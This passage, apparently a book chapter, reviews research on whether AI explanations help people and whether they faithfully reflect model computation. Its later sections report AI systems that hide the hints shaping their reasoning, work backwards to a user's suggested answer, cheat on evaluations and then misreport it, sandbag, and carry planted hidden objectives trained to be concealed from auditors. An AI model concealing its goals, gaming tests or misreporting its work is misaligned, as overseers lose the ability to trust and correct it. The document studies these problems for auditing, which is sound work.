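Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In all eight earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had appeared to improve accuracy, but the AI alone would have been more accurate than people using it. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87 percent. As in the made-up example of yes-or-no advice on 100 cases, people could improve just by deferring to the AI more often.

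The researchers therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

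People working with the AI scored higher than either alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 percent, the AI 84 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89 percent. Adding explanations did not significantly raise the combined score on any task. On the beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer scored 88 percent.

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5 percent better on the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues thought this might be because most people could easily spot those mistakes themselves.

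The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second-choice answer whenever it was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice, but did not make their final decisions significantly better. People can know that the AI may be wrong without knowing the right answer. Still, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants found the AI useful when it came with expert-written explanations of this kind, compared with 57 percent when it showed only its confidence. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, but accuracy did not rise with the ratings.

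Language models raise the same problem for far more people, because they usually give reasons without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answers came with explanations and with links to sources. The explanations gave reasons to think an answer was correct, which may not be the reasons a model produced it.

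| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown an explanation, people agreed more often with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Their accuracy on questions that Theta got wrong fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent. They rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. On this evidence, asking people whether a justification is good would not have separated right answers from wrong ones.

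Explanations still raised average accuracy, from 44.5 percent with the bare answer to 47.7 percent, when the model's right and wrong answers were weighted equally. This is because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. Accuracy was highest, at 52.6 percent, when participants saw sources without an explanation, even though they clicked on the sources in only about 28 percent of cases. These averages depend on how often the model is right. The researchers had also picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, which probably explains why participants agreed more often with the wrong answers when they saw only the bare answer.

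Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A more fluent model that avoided such contradictions would deprive people of this clue without necessarily being right more often.

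The problem is worse when an explanation is meant to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive systems persuaded people more than those from honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

Other researchers have used language models instead of human judges. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations of forecasts of a French household's electricity use. Explanations of this kind had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 in earlier tests for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The researchers set five tasks to see whether the explanations were useful, and collected 2,730 judgements from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

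In one task, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7 percent of the time when given the data, the importance of each feature and the forecaster's past accuracy, and 39.2 percent when also given a written explanation, a difference that was not significant. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. A control with placebo text suggested that having text to read raised the judges' confidence, whatever the text said. When the forecaster received unusual data, explanations appeared to make the judges worse at noticing that its forecast was unreliable.

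The two language models that Lukassen and colleagues used as judges are one of the "cheaper proxies" that Dietterich asked about, but a language model may respond to a paragraph of text quite differently from a person. The two models had also written the explanations, although each judged the other's work as well as its own. The results apply more directly to systems in which one model reads another's explanations and decides whether to raise an alarm.

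### What people's reactions are good for

Satisfaction matters partly because an explanation can help only if somebody reads it. The buyers in Dietterich's paradox may never have used the explanation facility, but they insisted on having it, and a company that left it out could have lost the sale. People who work beside a robot might also switch it off if they find its explanations tiresome.

*Asking Why in AI*, written before the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, expected the law to create a "right to explanation" for anyone about whom an algorithm makes a decision. Someone who wants to challenge a loan refusal can judge well whether the reasons are clear enough to answer, but cannot tell from the wording whether they are true. If the software rejected them because of their postcode but the letter cites their income, they may find the letter satisfactory and spend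 months disputing the wrong reason.

People can sometimes detect a poor explanation if they see enough cases. In the pilot for Bansal and colleagues' study, participants judged 50 beer reviews each, and some were confused when the highlighted words did not seem to match the AI's behaviour. Such a complaint could alert a developer to an explanation that misrepresents the model. A high rating after one or two examples is much weaker evidence about whether an explanation is accurate.

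The quality of the joint decision is a far more demanding measure than satisfaction, because a pleasant explanation scores well only if it improves the decision. A good experiment also compares the explanation with simpler help, such as showing the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues argued for testing the whole decision because easier tasks, such as guessing the model's output, can favour the wrong explanation. An analyst checking alarms or a doctor choosing a treatment needs an explanation mainly to make better decisions.

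The measure needs cases with known answers, and the people in these experiments were mostly online workers doing low-stakes tasks. It also doesn't cover situations missing from the test. Suppose a bail model has a back door, so that it gives sound advice unless a certain code appears in a defendant's file. Judges could try it on a thousand files without the code, decide well, predict its advice and rely on it only when it was right. They could be satisfied with its explanations, and the explanations could be true, because the back door played no part in the advice on those files.

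## Judging an explanation by what the model computes

The judges testing the bail model had only its advice and its explanations to go on. A developer can also alter a defendant's file, or part of the model itself, and check whether the explanation still holds. Tests of faithfulness work this way. They treat an explanation as a claim about what produced an output, and compare what the claim implies with what the model does. An explanation can pass at three levels of strictness:

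- *Prediction.* A person who applies the explanation to new cases gets the same outputs as the model.
- *Input intervention.* The output changes when someone changes a factor that the explanation names, and stays the same when they change a factor that it rules out.
- *Internal intervention.* The output changes in the expected way when someone changes the parts of the model that, according to the explanation, did the work.

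Suppose a spam filter can see whether an email contains a link and whether its sender is unknown, but uses only the sender. In 95 of 100 emails, the two features are either both present or both absent, so the explanation "because of the link" predicts 95 of the 100 decisions correctly. But adding or removing the link in every email, without changing the sender, changes none of the decisions, while changing only the sender reverses all 100. The wrong explanation predicts well only because links and unknown senders usually occur together, and if they always did, it would predict all 100 decisions correctly. The misleading rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students relied on the same kind of correlation.

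"Because the sender is unknown" passes both tests but leaves open how the filter identifies unknown senders. It might check an address book or search old messages. If both contain the same names, no change to an email can reveal which one the filter uses, but emptying the address book would.

### Heat maps of a scrambled network

In 2016, Dietterich asked how to keep explanations faithful to a system's mechanism. Selvaraj's test intervened on the input by restoring pixels to a blurred photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) started from a more basic requirement, that if a heat map explains a network, a different network should produce a different map.

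The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until nothing learned remained, and redrew the heat maps at each stage. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same maps. Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed a great deal, as did ordinary GradCAM maps. Other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it.

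Another test used a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each image. An edge detector, which uses no training data and no network, produced images very similar to those from the methods that failed. People may find a map convincing because it outlines a bird in the image, but these methods would outline the bird just as well for a network that could not recognise birds.

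The test is better at rejecting methods than at approving them, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its rejections also have limits, because the results depend on the images. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method passed. The paper also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

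Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating faithfulness from plausibility. In their view, people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argued against measuring faithfulness by how well people decide with the explanation's help. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. An entirely unfaithful explanation can therefore score well on the joint decision, the most demanding of the measures based on people.

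Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves something out. They wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say where a method is good enough. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They also noted that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They left evaluating this assumption for later, but the spam filter is a counterexample, because a version with an address book and a version that searches old messages could make identical decisions.

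### Replacing one part of a computation

To test an explanation at the internal level, a researcher has to change something inside the model. A language model computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word at each of its layers. The simplest change is *ablation*, which means setting some activations to zero or to their average value to find out what the model can no longer do.

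Ablation is crude because the same activations can carry several kinds of information. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Zeroing them may disrupt all three. *Activation patching* replaces them with activations from a similar prompt instead, so that only the difference between the prompts can affect the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

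1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other places in the network.

Suppose the model scores "Rome" 6 points above "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 6 points below it on the Louvre prompt. If patching activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run leaves "Paris" 3 points ahead, the patch has moved the score gap by 9 of the 12 points that separate the two prompts, or 75 percent. The patched activations therefore carry much of the information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

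A patch that copies activations from a run with a behaviour into a run without it tests whether those activations are *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. A patch in the other direction tests whether the activations it replaces are *necessary*. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one won't produce it, so a test of sufficiency can miss both. A test of necessity can miss both when either component is enough, because the behaviour persists after one is disrupted.

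Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70 percent of what an ablated component had contributed. A component that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would then appear to add only 3.

A patching result also applies only to the difference between the chosen prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts of the model that process the person's identity, but not the parts that make the answer a country, because those compute the same thing in both runs.

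### Tracing an answer through the model

Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing what the network represents there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to supply both with *attribution graphs*, diagrams of the steps between one prompt and one word of the model's answer. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, built them as follows:

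1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers of artificial neurons using "features". These are units inside the network, not measurements in the data. Few are active at any time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. For each prompt, they substituted the features for the neurons. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and added correction terms for whatever the features got wrong. On that prompt, the substitute then gave exactly the same output as the original.
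3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The contribution of a source s to a target t is a_s × w_(s→t), where a_s is how active the source is and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection.
4. They removed the nodes and connections with little influence on the answer. By default this cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about a fifth.
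5. They labelled the remaining features by hand and grouped similar ones together.
6. They suppressed or activated features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which may compute the same output in a different way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces the workings of an image generator, also tests its graphs by ablating features in the original model, because a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original.

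Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, the answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

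### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The graph showed two parallel routes. One produced a rough estimate of the total, near 92. The other used only the last digits, and contained features that work like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

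Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing features. When they suppressed those for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place while keeping the rough size of the total. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91. The same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is good but incomplete.

The schoolbook explanation would easily pass the two less strict tests. It predicts 95, and if someone changes 36 to 37, it predicts 96, which is what a model that can add will answer. Only evidence from inside the model counts against it. The explanation is partly right, because the model did add the last digits, but the graph shows that the model made a rough estimate instead of carrying.

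Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped how it adds without any need for a description. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59, but the model's explanation would mislead someone who wants to know how the model works.

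Researchers have also described more than one way that models add internally. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. They proposed that the models add by rotating these representations, and called this method the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that represents numbers on several circles and solves a small sum on each. For 6 + 8, the module computes that the total leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10.

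These accounts come from different models, so all of them could be right. They also overlap, because the last digit of a sum is its remainder when divided by 10. Ameisen and colleagues thought their features captured rough and precise versions of the Clock method, but some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, did not fit a cyclic description. An intervention can confirm that the last digits matter without establishing whether a table or a set of circles better describes how the model handles them.

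### Whether reasoning models mention a hint

Claude gave its account of the sum after answering. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. This text can affect the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written, but it may still leave out something else that affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment and repeats its method on newer models:

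1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the options. There are six types, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern, information hidden in metadata and information obtained unethically.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how many of these have written reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

If hints change 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgment rate is 25 percent. The other 60 cases are excluded because the hint made no visible difference. With this input intervention, the researchers know that the hint changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

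Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of a complete explanation. Training the models to get right answers raised the rates somewhat, but the improvement levelled off. In a separate test, models learned during training to exploit hints that earned them rewards, and mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

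Lindsey and colleagues traced such a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other totals, the written calculation ended at those totals too. In a comparison problem, one step required the square root of 64, which the model could work out. It correctly gave 8 for that step and reached the right answer whatever total the user suggested.

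Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) or expressed a user's opinion (53.9 percent).

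The higher rates show that the 2025 figures were not a fixed property of reasoning models. But it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better models, because the measurement is uncertain. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more often than chance.

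Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised, though a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, an end user who reads only the answer will learn about the hint far less often than an overseer who can read the reasoning.

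Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary use instead. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

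### Is an omission unfaithful?

The broadest recent criticism of written reasoning comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set four conditions for treating it as a faithful explanation:

- *Causal relevance*: the written steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer really follows from the reasoning, which is not a justification for a choice the model had made on other grounds.
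- *Completeness*: the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- *Soundness*: the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness fits the definition of faithfulness badly, because a model may reach its answer by a bad argument, and an accurate report of that argument would be faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat all four conditions as necessary.

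They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers that mentioned chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7 percent relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model was doing. In 3.1 percent, the reliance concerned safety, such as human oversight or a claim that a system was fit to deploy. Among the medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35. These papers' central claims would be in doubt if the reasoning were unfaithful.

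*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies to an earlier version of the argument, objecting that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation spreads over many components at once, so any summary in ordinary language has to leave some of it out. If the model's written reasoning omits the hint, that does not prove that the steps it does include are false.

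They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that did not mention it. They then replaced all of this reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the text had mattered. By this standard, more than 20 percent of the "unfaithful" reasoning was faithful in many settings, and as much as 60 percent in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps and checked whether its answer changed when it responded without written reasoning. For one model, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way contained a step that mattered.

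Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. They conclude that the models often left out the professor for lack of space, but that leaving out the other hints may be real unfaithfulness.

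This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13 percent of its attempts has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A person who reads a single answer would see no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time.

The reply's most important finding is that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for option A, and those arguments may then lead it to choose A. In that case the written reasoning does affect the decision, but a reader would still not learn that the professor's opinion influenced it, which is the fact they would most need to discount the answer. In the 2026 paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable amount of it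 is dangerous. They still want people to read the reasoning, which they consider useful for communication and monitoring, but they want further checks before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

Both groups also recommend looking inside the model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that many so-called tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then ablated them and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A close match between the concepts in the reasoning and those behind the answer was not reliable evidence that the concepts caused the answer, so a similarity score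 cannot replace an intervention.

Written steps also matter more for some tasks than for others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and finds that the difficulty of the task affects whether they carry through to what follows. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

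### The cost of looking inside

Internal tests avoid some weaknesses of written explanations but have serious weaknesses of their own. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

Some of the failures come from the substitute network. The best substitute for a small research model produced the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of test prompts. Correction terms make the substitute match the original on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malicious software written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction term, so they could not tell what led the model to refuse.

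Other failures come from copying the attention patterns without explaining them. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph led back to a feature marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model identified it.

The substitute also becomes less reliable over longer chains of steps. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. But when the researchers disturbed both networks in the same way, the networks' responses differed more with each layer, so a graph that is accurate about one step may still be wrong about the result of many.

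An accurate graph can also be too large to use. The full version may have millions of connections even for a short prompt, and after pruning it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The published diagrams contain only a handful of labelled boxes because people chose which features to group together and what to call them. Those choices can make a diagram plausible without making it accurate. Ameisen and colleagues admit to several mistakes in labelling features for arithmetic, where they could later check every label against all the possible sums. Labels for vaguer ideas, such as a harmful request, are much harder to check. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk by settling on their labels and groups before they saw the results of their interventions.

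*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for people without technical training, explains patching with a single swap between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A non-expert can follow this example, but the paper notes that researchers normally test many layers, word positions and pairs of prompts. The example therefore shows how the method works while providing little of the evidence that makes its results believable.

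An attribution graph would also miss the bail model's back door, unless someone happened to trace a file that contained the code.

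## Looking for objectives a model does not reveal

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but it did not serve to hide anything. An overseer faces a harder problem when training has made a model's explanations misleading on the subject the overseer is asking about.

A *hidden objective* is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked. Such a goal can arise without anything like malice. For example, if raters mark a model down whenever it mentions using a loophole, training may stop the model from mentioning the loophole but not from using it. An *alignment audit* is a systematic investigation of whether a model has unwanted or undisclosed objectives.

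Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and asks the model whether it has one. If a model with such an objective would admit it nine times in ten, a denial lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. If it would always deny it, even a detailed and well-argued denial leaves the chance at 5 percent, because models with and without the objective give the same answer. The overseer then needs evidence other than the model's own account, such as its training data, a record of its actions or measurements of its internal computation.

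A model's account of its own behavior can be weak evidence even when nobody has trained it to conceal anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and caught all five cheating, for example by looking up answers online. When AISI asked the models about it, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but an overseer who relied on their answers would have missed most of the cheating.

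### Early warnings, 2013–2017

Some researchers were worried about misleading systems before and during the 2015 grants, but mostly not the researchers who were working on explanation.

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) takes the overseer's perspective more directly than any of the four explanation projects did. It describes a common view that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and that being able to inspect it allows further checks. People can read the rules of a logic-based program and sometimes prove that it meets its specification, as engineers have done for pacemakers and parts of operating systems. Neural networks allow much less of this. The essay recommends investing more than usual in transparent methods and in making opaque ones clearer. It also raises the questions of whether a program with 100,000 rules is still transparent and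 how much transparency depends on the quality of the display people use to inspect the program.

The essay describes neural networks as hard to understand because they are complex, with their knowledge spread across thousands of numbers. It does not discuss systems whose outputs might mislead the person reading them. It surveys other people's methods for inspecting systems and adds no new ones.

Two of the 2015 grants came closer. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, proposed a system that would act as a human operator would have wanted, without needing approval for every step. The project summary published by the Future of Life Institute identifies two dangers: the system might predict the operator's wishes wrongly, and the operator might have to supervise work too complex for an unaided person to judge. The second is a general form of the problem overseers face. Christiano promised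 "concrete mechanisms", but the summary describes none.

Adrian Weller's grant was for a study of AI agents that police other agents. A policing agent would give the overseer a source of evidence other than the first agent's own denial. But the overseer would have to know that the policing agent is competent and does not share the fault it is looking for. Like Christiano's grant, Weller's began as a plan to look for a method.

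In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI, following Christiano, called this problem *informed oversight*. She gave a talk on it that summer, and also gave a version in the colloquium series where Dietterich had asked how to keep explanations faithful. The slides, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), describe the problem as how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its performance accurately.

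The example was a program that writes stories and receives a reward according to how good a person thinks they are. In the written version of the talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described three ways this could go wrong:

- A program much more intelligent than the reader might manipulate the reader into giving a bad story a high score.
- A less capable program might copy. Plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect, because the reader may have to search a great many texts.
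- The story might contain a hidden message, which could take far less computation to insert than to find.

The last two cases don't require a very intelligent program, only a task that is harder to check than to cheat on. The trouble also comes from rewarding the program for satisfying the reader. This is a more serious objection to user satisfaction than Dietterich's question marks. A rating that only measures satisfaction may be uninformative, but training a system to raise that rating pushes its errors toward whatever pleases the reader.

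Taylor asked whether a program could produce a report along with the story, to help the overseer judge the story. But a program rewarded for reports the overseer finds helpful may learn to write reports that only seem helpful. Taylor presented informed oversight as an open problem.

The funder, the Future of Life Institute, also knew about the problem. Richard Mallah's survey for the institute, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), covers the supervision of systems that are "complex and even potentially deceptive". Mallah calls informed oversight underexplored for highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors. In a few sentences on "adversarial transparency", he warns that once a system offers explanations, the function that produces them may become open to gaming. He refers readers to work on security and on programs that can read each other's code,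 but gives no test for a gamed explanation.

By January 2017 the same institute had funded robots that explained their journeys and had published a warning that explanations could be gamed. The warning applied to systems that learn from people's approval, and researchers could not test it properly until such systems were common. It had little bearing on CoBots, whose explanations came from hand-written templates.

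### Four teams and one planted objective

In an early direct test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective, then asked other people to find it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have flaws, and may give an answer a higher score for a feature that does not make it better. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing such flaws, for example giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to avoid revealing this when questioned. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had a general objective, to do whatever reward models score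 highly, and not just a set of separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, looked inside the model for interpretable features, and found prompts that got around its training to conceal the objective. One prompt had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it disclosed things it withheld when answering as the assistant.

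The result is encouraging for overseers with full access and discouraging for everyone else, but four teams and one model are very little evidence. The teams with full access received both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team cannot show which made the difference. The data may also have been unusually helpful because they included documents describing the flaws, which a developer would not have if its model picked up an objective by accident.

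In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a later auditing game, which tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models for testing the auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead of people, and 56 models instead of one.

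The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and chose 14 behaviours to train into it. One version flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Each behaviour was trained in two ways, either with 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents that described it.

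At first the models often revealed their planted behaviours when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something. The researchers therefore trained every model not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and the two forms of training.

An audit went as follows:

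1. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool.
2. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. It then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Another language model checked whether any of the ten was right.

The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to more than 11,000 audits.

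| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

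The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Often it did not try a technique at all, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used it.

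Tools that read or change a model's internal activations did less well. On models trained with documents and the weaker concealment, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the success of the teams that looked inside Marks and colleagues' model, but those teams were made up of people, whereas the figures measure what a fairly small AI agent could do with a tool's output. A skilled person might have done more with the same output.

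Some of the failures support this reading. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. An internal tool gave the investigator a strong clue by picking out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Similarly, an analyst can have a true explanation of an alarm and still reach the wrong verdict.

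The internal adjustment for honesty failed in another way. Because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have, their admissions could be as unreliable as denials, and the investigator spent its time on false leads.

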